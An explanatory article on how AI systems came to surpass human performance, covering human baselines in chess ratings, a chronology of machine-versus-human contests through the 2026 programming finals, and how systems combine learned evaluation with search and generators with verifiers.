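# How AI Came to Outperform People in More and More Domains, and the Role of Systems That Combine Several Techniques

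## What it means for a machine to exceed human ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require a human mind, such as writing, playing games, proving theorems or recognising what is in a picture. For most of the field's history, the best people were far ahead at nearly all of these tasks. Machines first overtook them at a few board games, and now also outperform them in competitive programming and in some contests of forecasting and persuasion. Many of the recent results come from systems that combine several techniques, such as a program that writes answers and another that checks them.

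Reports that a machine outperformed people often leave out which people. In the strict sense, a superhuman machine is better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. A weaker claim needs a specified comparison group, which may be untrained people, practitioners, experts, the best individual, or the best team with tools. The human baseline is that group's measured score on the same task, and a faulty baseline can make an ordinary machine look exceptional.

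### Chess and its comparison groups

Chess is a convenient example because one scale covers everybody who plays. The Elo system gives each player a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

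Under the Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 0.91.

In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 800, the average player 1500 and a professional 2200, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The human range therefore runs from about 800 to 2882, though its lower end is not well defined. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner nearer 1000 and a strong club player at 1800. A program rated 1800 would beat most people who play chess, but the Elo formula predicts that it would score only about two points in a thousand games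 against Carlsen at his peak.

By AI Impacts' count, machines passed the top human chess rating only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list. Garry Kasparov's best rating was 2851. Many people date superhuman chess from 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. But a match is only a few games against one opponent, and AI Impacts points out that winning it did not give Deep Blue the higher rating.

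The world champion is not always the best player. In November 2026 the reigning chess champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, ranked 26th in the world with a rating of 2710, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). Carlsen led the December list with 2804, according to Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026). A program could have beaten the champion that November and still had a lower rating than two dozen people.

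Engines have since far surpassed all of them, though the gap is harder to measure than the ratings suggest. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) put the engine Lc0 at 3610, making it the first program above 3600 on the Swedish list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the engine Stockfish 18 ratings of 3829 and 4093, 264 points apart, in two chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. An Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it, and these engines earn their ratings against each other. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from an engine's therefore gives only a rough idea of the gap. The same caution applies to the 2006 date.

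The last comparison is with a champion who uses an engine. "Freestyle" tournaments let people use computers without restriction. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by such teams with 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008, and used Stockfish 4 to judge every move. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's own choice, but came out slightly behind by the average size of their errors. Later evidence is thinner, and the two sources here offer a personal account and an opinion rather than measurements. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster working with Rybka describes following its top suggestion into the decisive mistake against Stockfish. In *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion of games with days to think over each move, a former highly ranked player argues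 that people still help by finding errors in opening books and by comparing several engines. A team can always play its engine's moves, so this comparison depends on whether the person adds anything, and in chess that advantage seems to have become small.

Another weakness of ratings is that they are averages. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a chess system that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. Burden separates performance, the score on a particular test, from capability, the underlying ability, which evaluators must infer from many scores and the difficulty of each item. Two systems that both solve 99% of a set of mazes may differ widely in ability if the mazes were easy.

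### How good, and at how many things

A chess engine can beat any person at chess but cannot write a letter. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework named Levels of AGI, which separates performance, or how well a system does compared with people, from generality, or the range of tasks over which it does so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The examples below are from the paper, as of September 2023.

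| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
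| 5. Superhuman | better than all people | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none |

Among narrow systems, Stockfish is at the highest level, and Deep Blue is one level below it despite beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general system is placed at a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Emerging overall.

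That row is out of date because language models have improved a great deal since. A leading model of 2026 still belongs in the general column, and on written work it would probably rate Competent or higher. It is hard to tell whether it does so on most cognitive tasks, because *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) judged the systems of its time narrower overall than well-educated people but far ahead of them on some tasks. Researchers use the terms "uneven profile" and "jaggedness" for high ability at some tasks combined with low ability at others that people find easy, a difference that a single level hides.

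A program's rating depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues take their percentiles from adults who already have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues would rate a program at the median of regular chess players as only Competent, but it would probably place near the top of a representative sample, since most adults seldom play. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the generality axis allows only "narrow" or "general", and proposed five grades of breadth, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

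### The basic techniques

Chess engines owe much of their strength to search. An engine tries possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then picks the line that leads to the best position it can find. Search works on any problem that breaks down into choices a program can explore.

Other techniques let a program improve from data or experience, and this training produces a model. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers, such as X-ray images with their diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers. In reinforcement learning, the program learns without being given the right answers. It acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards the actions that earned rewards. A chess program can learn this way by playing against itself.

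A symbolic solver applies fixed rules of logic or algebra to statements in a formal notation. If the rules are sound and the program has no bugs, any answer it returns follows from the premises.

Developers train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After further training, it can answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Researchers compare such systems with one another, or with people, using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

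### Tools, models and systems

Stockfish is a single-purpose tool, built only to play chess. A general-purpose model, today usually a large language model, is a single trained model that people use for many tasks. Burden explains that this breadth makes testing much harder because users can combine tasks, such as solving an equation through poetry in Latin. The number of test cases an evaluator needs grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

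An integrated system, sometimes called a "compound AI system", combines several techniques or components to do a task. For example, a language model might draft an answer, look up facts, run code and pass the result to a verifier, which checks whether the answer is right. The program around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts, is called the scaffold, or "harness".

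A system can be both "single-purpose" and "integrated", because the first label describes how many tasks it does and the second describes how many parts it has. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the leading players of the board game Go, did only one task but combined search with trained networks.

Comparing AI with people requires deciding whether to test a model alone or the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and a bare model's score would not show how the product performs with its tools. They concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the tools and software around it, as though a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history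 quiz, its score no longer reflects memory. At the least, they argue, the people in the baseline should have the same tools, as in freestyle chess. Morris and colleagues think the right comparison depends on the task. For a self-driving car, they suggest, it may be a driver with modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

### Two senses of "gradual"

People who call AI progress gradual may mean either of two things. Progress is gradual within a domain if performance on one task rises in small steps, without a jump past the human range. It is gradual across domains if machines overtake people at different times in different domains. Either can be true without the other, as the invented scores below illustrate. A score of 0 represents a beginner and 100 the best person.

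| Invented case | Task | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and together | A | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 | 110 |
| | B | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 105 |
| | C | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 110 |
| Sudden and scattered | A | 0 | 110 | 115 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

In the slow-and-together case, progress is gradual within each domain but abrupt across them. Anyone who follows a single task can watch machines improve for years, but machines overtake people in all three tasks in the same year. In the sudden-and-scattered case, the people who do task B get no warning from their own field, though they have had two years to consider what happened in task A. Progress can also be gradual both within and across domains, or abrupt in both. How gradual it looks depends partly on how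 often someone measures it, since a jump between two yearly tests may be a steady rise in monthly ones.

### Where people disagree

One dispute is about the crossing time, which is how long machines take to pass from one stated point of the human range to a higher one. Summaries by AI Impacts (2020) give around 50 years for chess and over 30 for Go, both from beginner to superhuman. They give about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional, and only three for sorting photographs by content, from untrained to trained human level. Part of the spread comes from these differences in start and end points.

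Another question is whether progress in different domains has a common cause. If general-purpose models improve many abilities together, the dates at which machines overtake people should cluster, whereas they should be more scattered if each domain requires its own methods and data. Uneven abilities across tasks are evidence against the simplest version of a common cause, but a shared cause could still improve performance on some tasks faster than others.

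People also disagree about how far machines can surpass the best human performance. In chess there was plenty of room. By July 2020 the top engine had a rating of 3558, and AI Impacts knew of no upper bound. Forecasting may be different, because the outcome of an election or a war depends partly on chance, and even an ideal forecaster would have some error, called irreducible error. Where the best people already come close to that minimum, a machine can match them but can beat them only slightly.

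The last dispute is over what deserves credit when a language model with tools, repeated attempts and a verifier outperforms experts. The gain may come from the model or from the combination. Running the same model with and without these additions can help separate the two, and the answer bears on whether the next gain is more likely to come from a better model or from better engineering around the existing one.

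## The tasks on which machines now outperform people

The table lists by date the main contests between machines and people, which go back decades. Some entries do not show a machine beating the best people, but the table includes them because lists of AI milestones often do.

| Task | Year | System | Comparison group | Result | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1994 | Chinook | world champion Marion Tinsley | six draws, then Tinsley withdrew | search, tables of solved endgames |
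| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | world champion Garry Kasparov | won 3½–2½ | search on special chips, hand-written scoring of positions |
| Othello | 1997 | Logistello | world champion Takeshi Murakami | won 6–0 | search, scoring learned from past games |
| Scrabble | 2006 | Quackle | former world champion David Boys | won 3–2 | word list, simulation of later turns |
| Image classification | 2015 | a Microsoft network | one trained person | 4.94% errors against 5.1% | supervised learning |
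| Go | 2016–2017 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, then top-ranked Ke Jie | won 4–1, then 3–0 | search, supervised and reinforcement learning |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2017 | Libratus | four specialist professionals | won over 120,000 hands | self-play, fresh calculation during each hand |
| Shogi | 2017 | Ponanza | titleholder Amahiko Sato | won 2–0 | search, scoring learned from games |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | ranked online players | above 99.8% of them | supervised and reinforcement learning |
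| Dota 2, reduced version | 2019 | OpenAI Five | world champion team OG | won 2–0 | reinforcement learning through self-play |
| Protein structure prediction | 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | expert teams with their own software | first by a wide margin | supervised learning, search of sequence databases |
| Drone racing | 2023 | Swift | three champion pilots | won 15 of 25 races | reinforcement learning in simulation, image recognition |
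| Table tennis | 2024 | a Google DeepMind robot | players from beginner to advanced | won 13 of 29 matches | reinforcement learning, a controller that chooses among strokes |
| Programming, university finals (ICPC) | 2025 | OpenAI's system | best student team | 12 problems against 11 | several reasoning models |
| Programming, AtCoder heuristic final | 2025 | an OpenAI model | 12 finalists | second place | a reasoning model |
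| Programming, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 2025 | ALE-Agent | 804 participants | first place | two companies' language models, repeated attempts |
| Programming, AtCoder heuristic final | 2026 | OpenAI's system | 12 finalists | first place | a language model with a scaffold |
| Programming, AtCoder algorithm final | 2026 | OpenAI's system | 12 finalists | 8,300 points against 4,300 | a language model with a small scaffold |
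| Programming, school olympiad (IOI) | 2026 | a Nemotron system | best student | 535.4 points against 498.27 | a specialised language model |

### Board games and cards

The 1994 draughts match is weaker evidence than its place in lists of machine victories suggests. Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games since 1950, and he had beaten Chinook in a match two years earlier. In 1994 he withdrew because of ill health after six draws, so Chinook took the title without winning a game. Stronger evidence came in 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and the other developers of Chinook published a proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A program that follows the proof cannot lose and cannot improve, so draughts is one task on which machines have reached the limit of possible performance.

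Machines clearly outperform people at Othello and shogi. Murakami lost all six of his Othello games against Logistello. Sato lost only two shogi games to Ponanza in 2017, but he held the Meijin, one of the most prestigious titles in shogi, and programs soon increased their lead over people. Later that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest shogi programs after learning the game from its rules by playing against itself. The same method, with a separately trained network for each game, also produced very strong play in chess and Go.

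Computers took longer to master Go than chess, partly because Go has about 10^172 legal positions and chess about 10^46. Programmers also never found a good hand-written rule for scoring a Go position, so AlphaGo learned to score positions. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of strong players, then let it improve by playing itself, and used the resulting networks to guide a search. Its wins over Lee and Ke showed it was superhuman in ordinary play. However, researchers found that even a good amateur could beat a leading later program by surrounding stones in a particular way.

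In poker the players cannot see each other's cards, so a program cannot simply search forward from a known position. It has to work out how often to bet, fold or bluff so that an opponent cannot exploit the pattern. Libratus calculated a broad strategy before the match by playing against itself, then refined it for the situation in each hand. Luck dominates a short match, so the organisers scheduled 120,000 hands and dealt the same cards to pairs of professionals with the sides reversed. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets. A successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In the simpler two-player game with fixed bet sizes, researchers had already calculated a strategy in 2015 so close to perfect that a person could play against it for a lifetime without gathering enough evidence to show that it was beatable.

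It is less certain that machines outperform people at Scrabble. Boys had won the world championship in 1995 but was not the reigning champion, and luck affects the result because players draw their tiles at random. The 3–2 score also gives little information about which side was stronger, since a best-of-five match produces a winner even when the players are equal.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

Some lists date machine mastery of Dota 2 to 2018 and of StarCraft II to 2019. Neither entry is right in the strict sense.

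In StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time on a map that they can see only in part. In matches that Google DeepMind made public in January 2019, its program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. Neither was the best player in the world, and AlphaStar could take in every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A version that had to move the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. Later that year, AlphaStar played anonymously on public servers with tighter limits on its view and speed. It reached the top league with each of the game's three factions and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players, though some people still rated higher.

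Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five lost to professional teams in August 2018, so it was not yet superhuman. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. The players could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, although choosing characters is a large part of the strategy. OpenAI then let the public play under the same restriction, and the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. OpenAI Five was probably superhuman at this restricted game, but OpenAI ended its public matches without holding one with the full set of characters.

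### Images, proteins and physical contests

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a program must sort into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five guesses. The human error rate of 5.1% came from a single researcher, who practised on some of the images and then labelled 1,500 others. A second person with less practice got about 12% wrong. Microsoft's network therefore did slightly better in 2015 than one well-prepared person. A panel that included specialists, such as a dog breeder and a botanist, might have made fewer errors than either.

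Many claims about language models also depend on a human baseline that is lower than the best human score. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, expresses the best model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline. By this measure, leading systems match or exceed the baseline on ImageNet and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and have reached or approached it on PhD-level science questions. But the survey cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, from 2% of the questions in one to 42% in another. Invalid questions could account for a model's lead of a few points over people. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

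The evidence for AlphaFold 2 is much stronger, though its comparison group is unusual. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. In CASP, a blind test held every two years, research teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable to laboratory results. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

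No one predicts protein structures unaided. AlphaFold 2 beat the best of the other entrants, which were expert teams that could combine their own judgement with software. This is a harder standard than beating an individual. The system combined two techniques, searching databases for related proteins and passing the results to a network trained on known structures.

In physical contests, a machine must also work with cameras and motors and cope with the delay between seeing and acting. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions in 2023 over a course of gates. One neural network found the gates in the camera image, other software combined this with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, and a controller trained in simulation chose the thrust and turns. Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time for a full race, about half a second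 ahead of the best human time. All the races took place on one indoor track, where the pilots had a week to practise. Swift's performance was superhuman on that course, by a modest margin, but it is little evidence of how the drone would race outdoors in changing light.

The table-tennis robot was well below that level in the tests that Google DeepMind described in 2024. It played like a competent amateur, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to all the advanced ones. The matches used adapted rules in which the people always served, because the robot could not.

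### School and university programming contests

In competitive programming, contestants have a few hours to write programs that solve precisely stated problems. An automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests, so the result, as in chess, does not depend on anyone's opinion. Unlike in chess, the tasks are new each time.

The International Olympiad in Informatics is the main programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI's system placed at the 49th percentile in 2024 and at the 98th a year later, when only five of 330 students finished ahead of it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a system that beat the top student's score in 2026, with 535.4 points out of 600 against 498.27. The system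 was built on Nemotron, a family of language models from the chip company Nvidia, and worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students.

To prepare their models for this kind of contest, the Nemotron developers gathered 22,000 problems and trained the models on machine-written, step-by-step solutions. They also developed GenCorrect, a procedure in which a model writes a range of solutions, gets feedback on them and revises them. On the 2025 olympiad problems, a small Nemotron model scored 130 points before the training, 291 after it and 468 with GenCorrect. The gold-medal threshold was 438.3. The developers used these findings to design the larger system they entered in 2026. They reported its score themselves, and it beat the best teenagers of that year, so how it would do against the best adults is unknown.

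At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for teams of three university students, OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models that it said it had not trained for the event, according to The Decoder. These are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. St. Petersburg State University placed first among the student teams with 11 problems (ICPC final scoreboard, 2025). Google's system solved ten, according to 안's Korean report on the new coding models, *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Both companies' systems solved one problem that no university team solved.

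### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest platform, invites 12 of the world's best competitors to each of the two divisions of its annual World Tour Finals. In the algorithm division, every problem has an exact answer, and a program either earns the points or does not. In the heuristic division, the problem is too large for anyone to find the perfect answer in the time available, so contestants look for the best answer they can find.

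The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI entered the 2025 heuristic final with a model that ran for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the people. The model led for much of the day. Near the end, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. The model beat every other human finalist. OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division that year, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

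A machine won a smaller AtCoder event five months later. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, entered its ALE-Agent in a four-hour online heuristic contest in December 2025 and finished ahead of 804 people. The task was to plan the production of machines that make other machines. ALE-Agent valued machines that were not yet running as though they already were, an approach the problem setters had not expected. The agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at a cost of about $1,300. But the win did not make it the highest-rated player, just as Deep Blue's had not. CNews's *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) adds that its overall rating would have placed it only 66th among active users, and that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

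The 2026 finals gave a much clearer result. The heuristic contest came first and lasted two days. Contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a stage of 20 by 20 squares, and had to produce 100 different levels of brightness. As 안 explains, they could change the parts at most 200 times, so they could not rebuild the stage for each level. They needed one layout that could produce many levels with few changes. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking came from different tests than the scores shown during the contest, so a program tuned to the earlier tests would have gained little.

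The organisers had chosen a problem they thought would favour people, according to Understanding AI. A human competitor briefly led on the second day, but OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score. That ratio is hard to interpret, because the last improvements may be far harder than the first. Dębiak offered a more useful measure, guessing that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the machine, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict.

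The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. The human finalists included the Belarusian competitor known as tourist, whom AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) lists first in the qualifying ranking with a rating of 3797. The Chinese competitor jiangly solved problem A before OpenAI's system did. After two hours the system had solved A, B and C but was stuck on D and E, which observers considered unusually hard even for this contest. It solved D after about three hours and E after nearly six, following five wrong submissions.

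AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C and 2,500 each for D and E, so OpenAI's 8,300 points were full marks. No human finalist solved C or E. The best human score, 4,300, must therefore have come from solving A, B and D, and D was one of the two hardest problems.

The Decoder reports that Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the broadcast. He said it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and a small scaffold for using more computing power on a problem. It had no internet access. In tests on earlier AtCoder contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour, and he found problems D and E much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the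 2026 problems six months earlier. His description suggests that most of the year's progress came from the model. But The Decoder gives no figure for the computing power and no score for the model without the scaffold, so the contest result alone is not enough to confirm this.

The two finals had only six problems in total, the same as the number of games in Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, and OpenAI sponsored the event. But the margins were far larger than Deep Blue's, and the opponents included many of the strongest competitors alive. Competitive programming is now a clear case of machines outperforming people, at least in contests of this kind and length. According to Understanding AI, people have probably had their last realistic chance of winning such a contest against the best models, though human programmers are not yet obsolete. Working programmers seldom receive problems stated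 as precisely as the ones in these contests.

Reports from later in the year suggest the same conclusion but offer less evidence. In November, 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) described a problem that took GPT 12 minutes to solve and a contest's champion 109. A time on one problem is much weaker evidence than a place in a full contest.

### Altman's claim about scientists

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the broadest claim of 2026 at the opening of an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. He said that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year but was now "mostly smarter than them", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* (2026) notes that he offered no concrete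 evidence for the comparison.

At the same event, Altman said that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by running 10,000 copies of an upcoming model together for about four days. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The National could not immediately verify the claim. Dir.bg reports that one mathematician accused OpenAI of unfairly using his research, and that the company's published proofs look technically correct but are so hard to follow that checking them in detail may take years.

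Even a correct proof would show only that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. That is a narrower claim than Altman's, because scientists also choose which questions to pursue, design experiments and notice when a result makes no sense, and a proof does not test those abilities.

### From closed tasks to open ones

The early entries in the table are mostly closed tasks. A board game has fixed rules, a definite end and a result that both sides can agree on. Image classification and protein prediction are less clearly defined, but each prediction still has a reference answer. Drone racing takes place in the physical world, but time still determines the result. AtCoder's heuristic division leaves the method and the form of the solution open, although a program still calculates the score.

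Some of the newer claims concern forecasting and persuasion. Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known, sometimes months later, and persuasion is measured by whether other people change their minds or give money. The results depend on which questions the organisers ask, which listeners they recruit and how much effort the human competitors make. A machine can still beat the best people at such tasks, but showing this takes a more carefully designed comparison than a match against a champion.

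## How several AI techniques are combined in one system

Many of the systems in the table of contests combine two or more techniques. Five arrangements are common. A learned evaluation can guide a search, a generator can propose answers for a verifier to check, a language model can call outside tools, several models can pool their answers, and a router can choose a model for each request. A single system often uses more than one of these arrangements.

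### A learned evaluation guides a search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so a program that examined every continuation would have to search about 10^360 sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. A program can stop partway through a line of play and estimate who is winning, and it can concentrate on plausible moves. AlphaGo used a separate neural network for each. Its value network estimated the likely result from a position, and its policy network gave every legal move a probability.

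The developers trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. When they trained the value network on complete games from the server, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. They solved this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

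AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure named Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through thousands of simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows the moves that score highest under a selection rule until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in the new position, and the program stores these numbers.
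3. The program estimates how good the position is. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and to the result of one fast game, in which a much simpler policy chose the moves to the end.
4. The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move and updates each move's average value.

The selection rule determines where the search spends its effort. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give it in full for AlphaGo Zero, a later version. In position s, the program examines the move a with the highest value of

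Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move at the start, N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have chosen it, and the sum under the square root counts visits to all moves in the position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, although *AlphaViT* (2024) notes that the original AlphaZero raised it slowly as the search went on.

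The invented figures below illustrate the rule after 100 simulations, with c = 1 and values from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program tries B in the next simulation. Move A has a better average, but the program has already examined it so often that its bonus is almost zero. The program doesn't try C yet because the network gave it a probability of only 1%. If A's average stays at 0.30, the program needs more than 900 simulations in this position before it first tries C. When the simulations end, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, since a high average from only a few visits could be due to chance.

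A network that plays better alone can work worse inside the search. The version of AlphaGo's policy network trained by self-play won more than 80% of games against the version trained on human moves, yet the weaker version was the better source of P, the prior probability of each move. Silver, Huang and their co-authors suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

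AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the fast playouts, and used one network for both jobs. It also trained that network on the results of its own search. In each position of a self-play game, 1,600 simulations produced a set of visit counts, which the program converted into move probabilities π. These were usually much better than the network's own first guess, p. At the end of the game the program recorded the winner, z, and adjusted the network to reduce

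(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises errors in v, the predicted result, and the middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, which helps to prevent memorisation. A better network made the next search stronger, and that search gave the network better targets to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in about three days.

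AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish at the time examined 70 million. AlphaZero's neural network made up for the difference by directing the search to the most promising lines. They also argue that the network works well with Monte Carlo tree search. A conventional engine assumes the best reply at every turn, so one badly misjudged position can determine its move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out.

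The main drawback is the computing power required, and over time developers shifted much of it from play to training. The largest version of AlphaGo in the 2016 paper ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaZero played on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, but its developers used 5,000 such chips to generate the training games.

The search can fail when the network misjudges all the positions in the same way, because averaging does not remove a shared error. This may partly explain why amateurs could beat a strong Go program by encircling its stones. A good move with a very low P may also go unexamined, as move C nearly did. To reduce that risk in training, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position.

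AlphaZero also needs the exact rules of the game to know which position follows each move, and few tasks outside games have such rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later program, MuZero, which searches using a learned model of the game. MuZero doesn't need the rules during the search, but its learned model is another component that can be wrong. Mathematics is a better fit for AlphaZero's method because the rules of a formal proof are exact. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) uses the same selection rule to choose which proof step to try next.

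### A generator proposes and a verifier checks

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A language model writes variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting points for more variants. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user has to supply the evaluator and a complete first program, which can be very crude. The system then repeats these steps:

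1. It draws one program from a database to serve as the parent, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions about the problem.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, usually as pieces of code to find and replace.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through the evaluator.
5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores, so that later prompts can draw on them.

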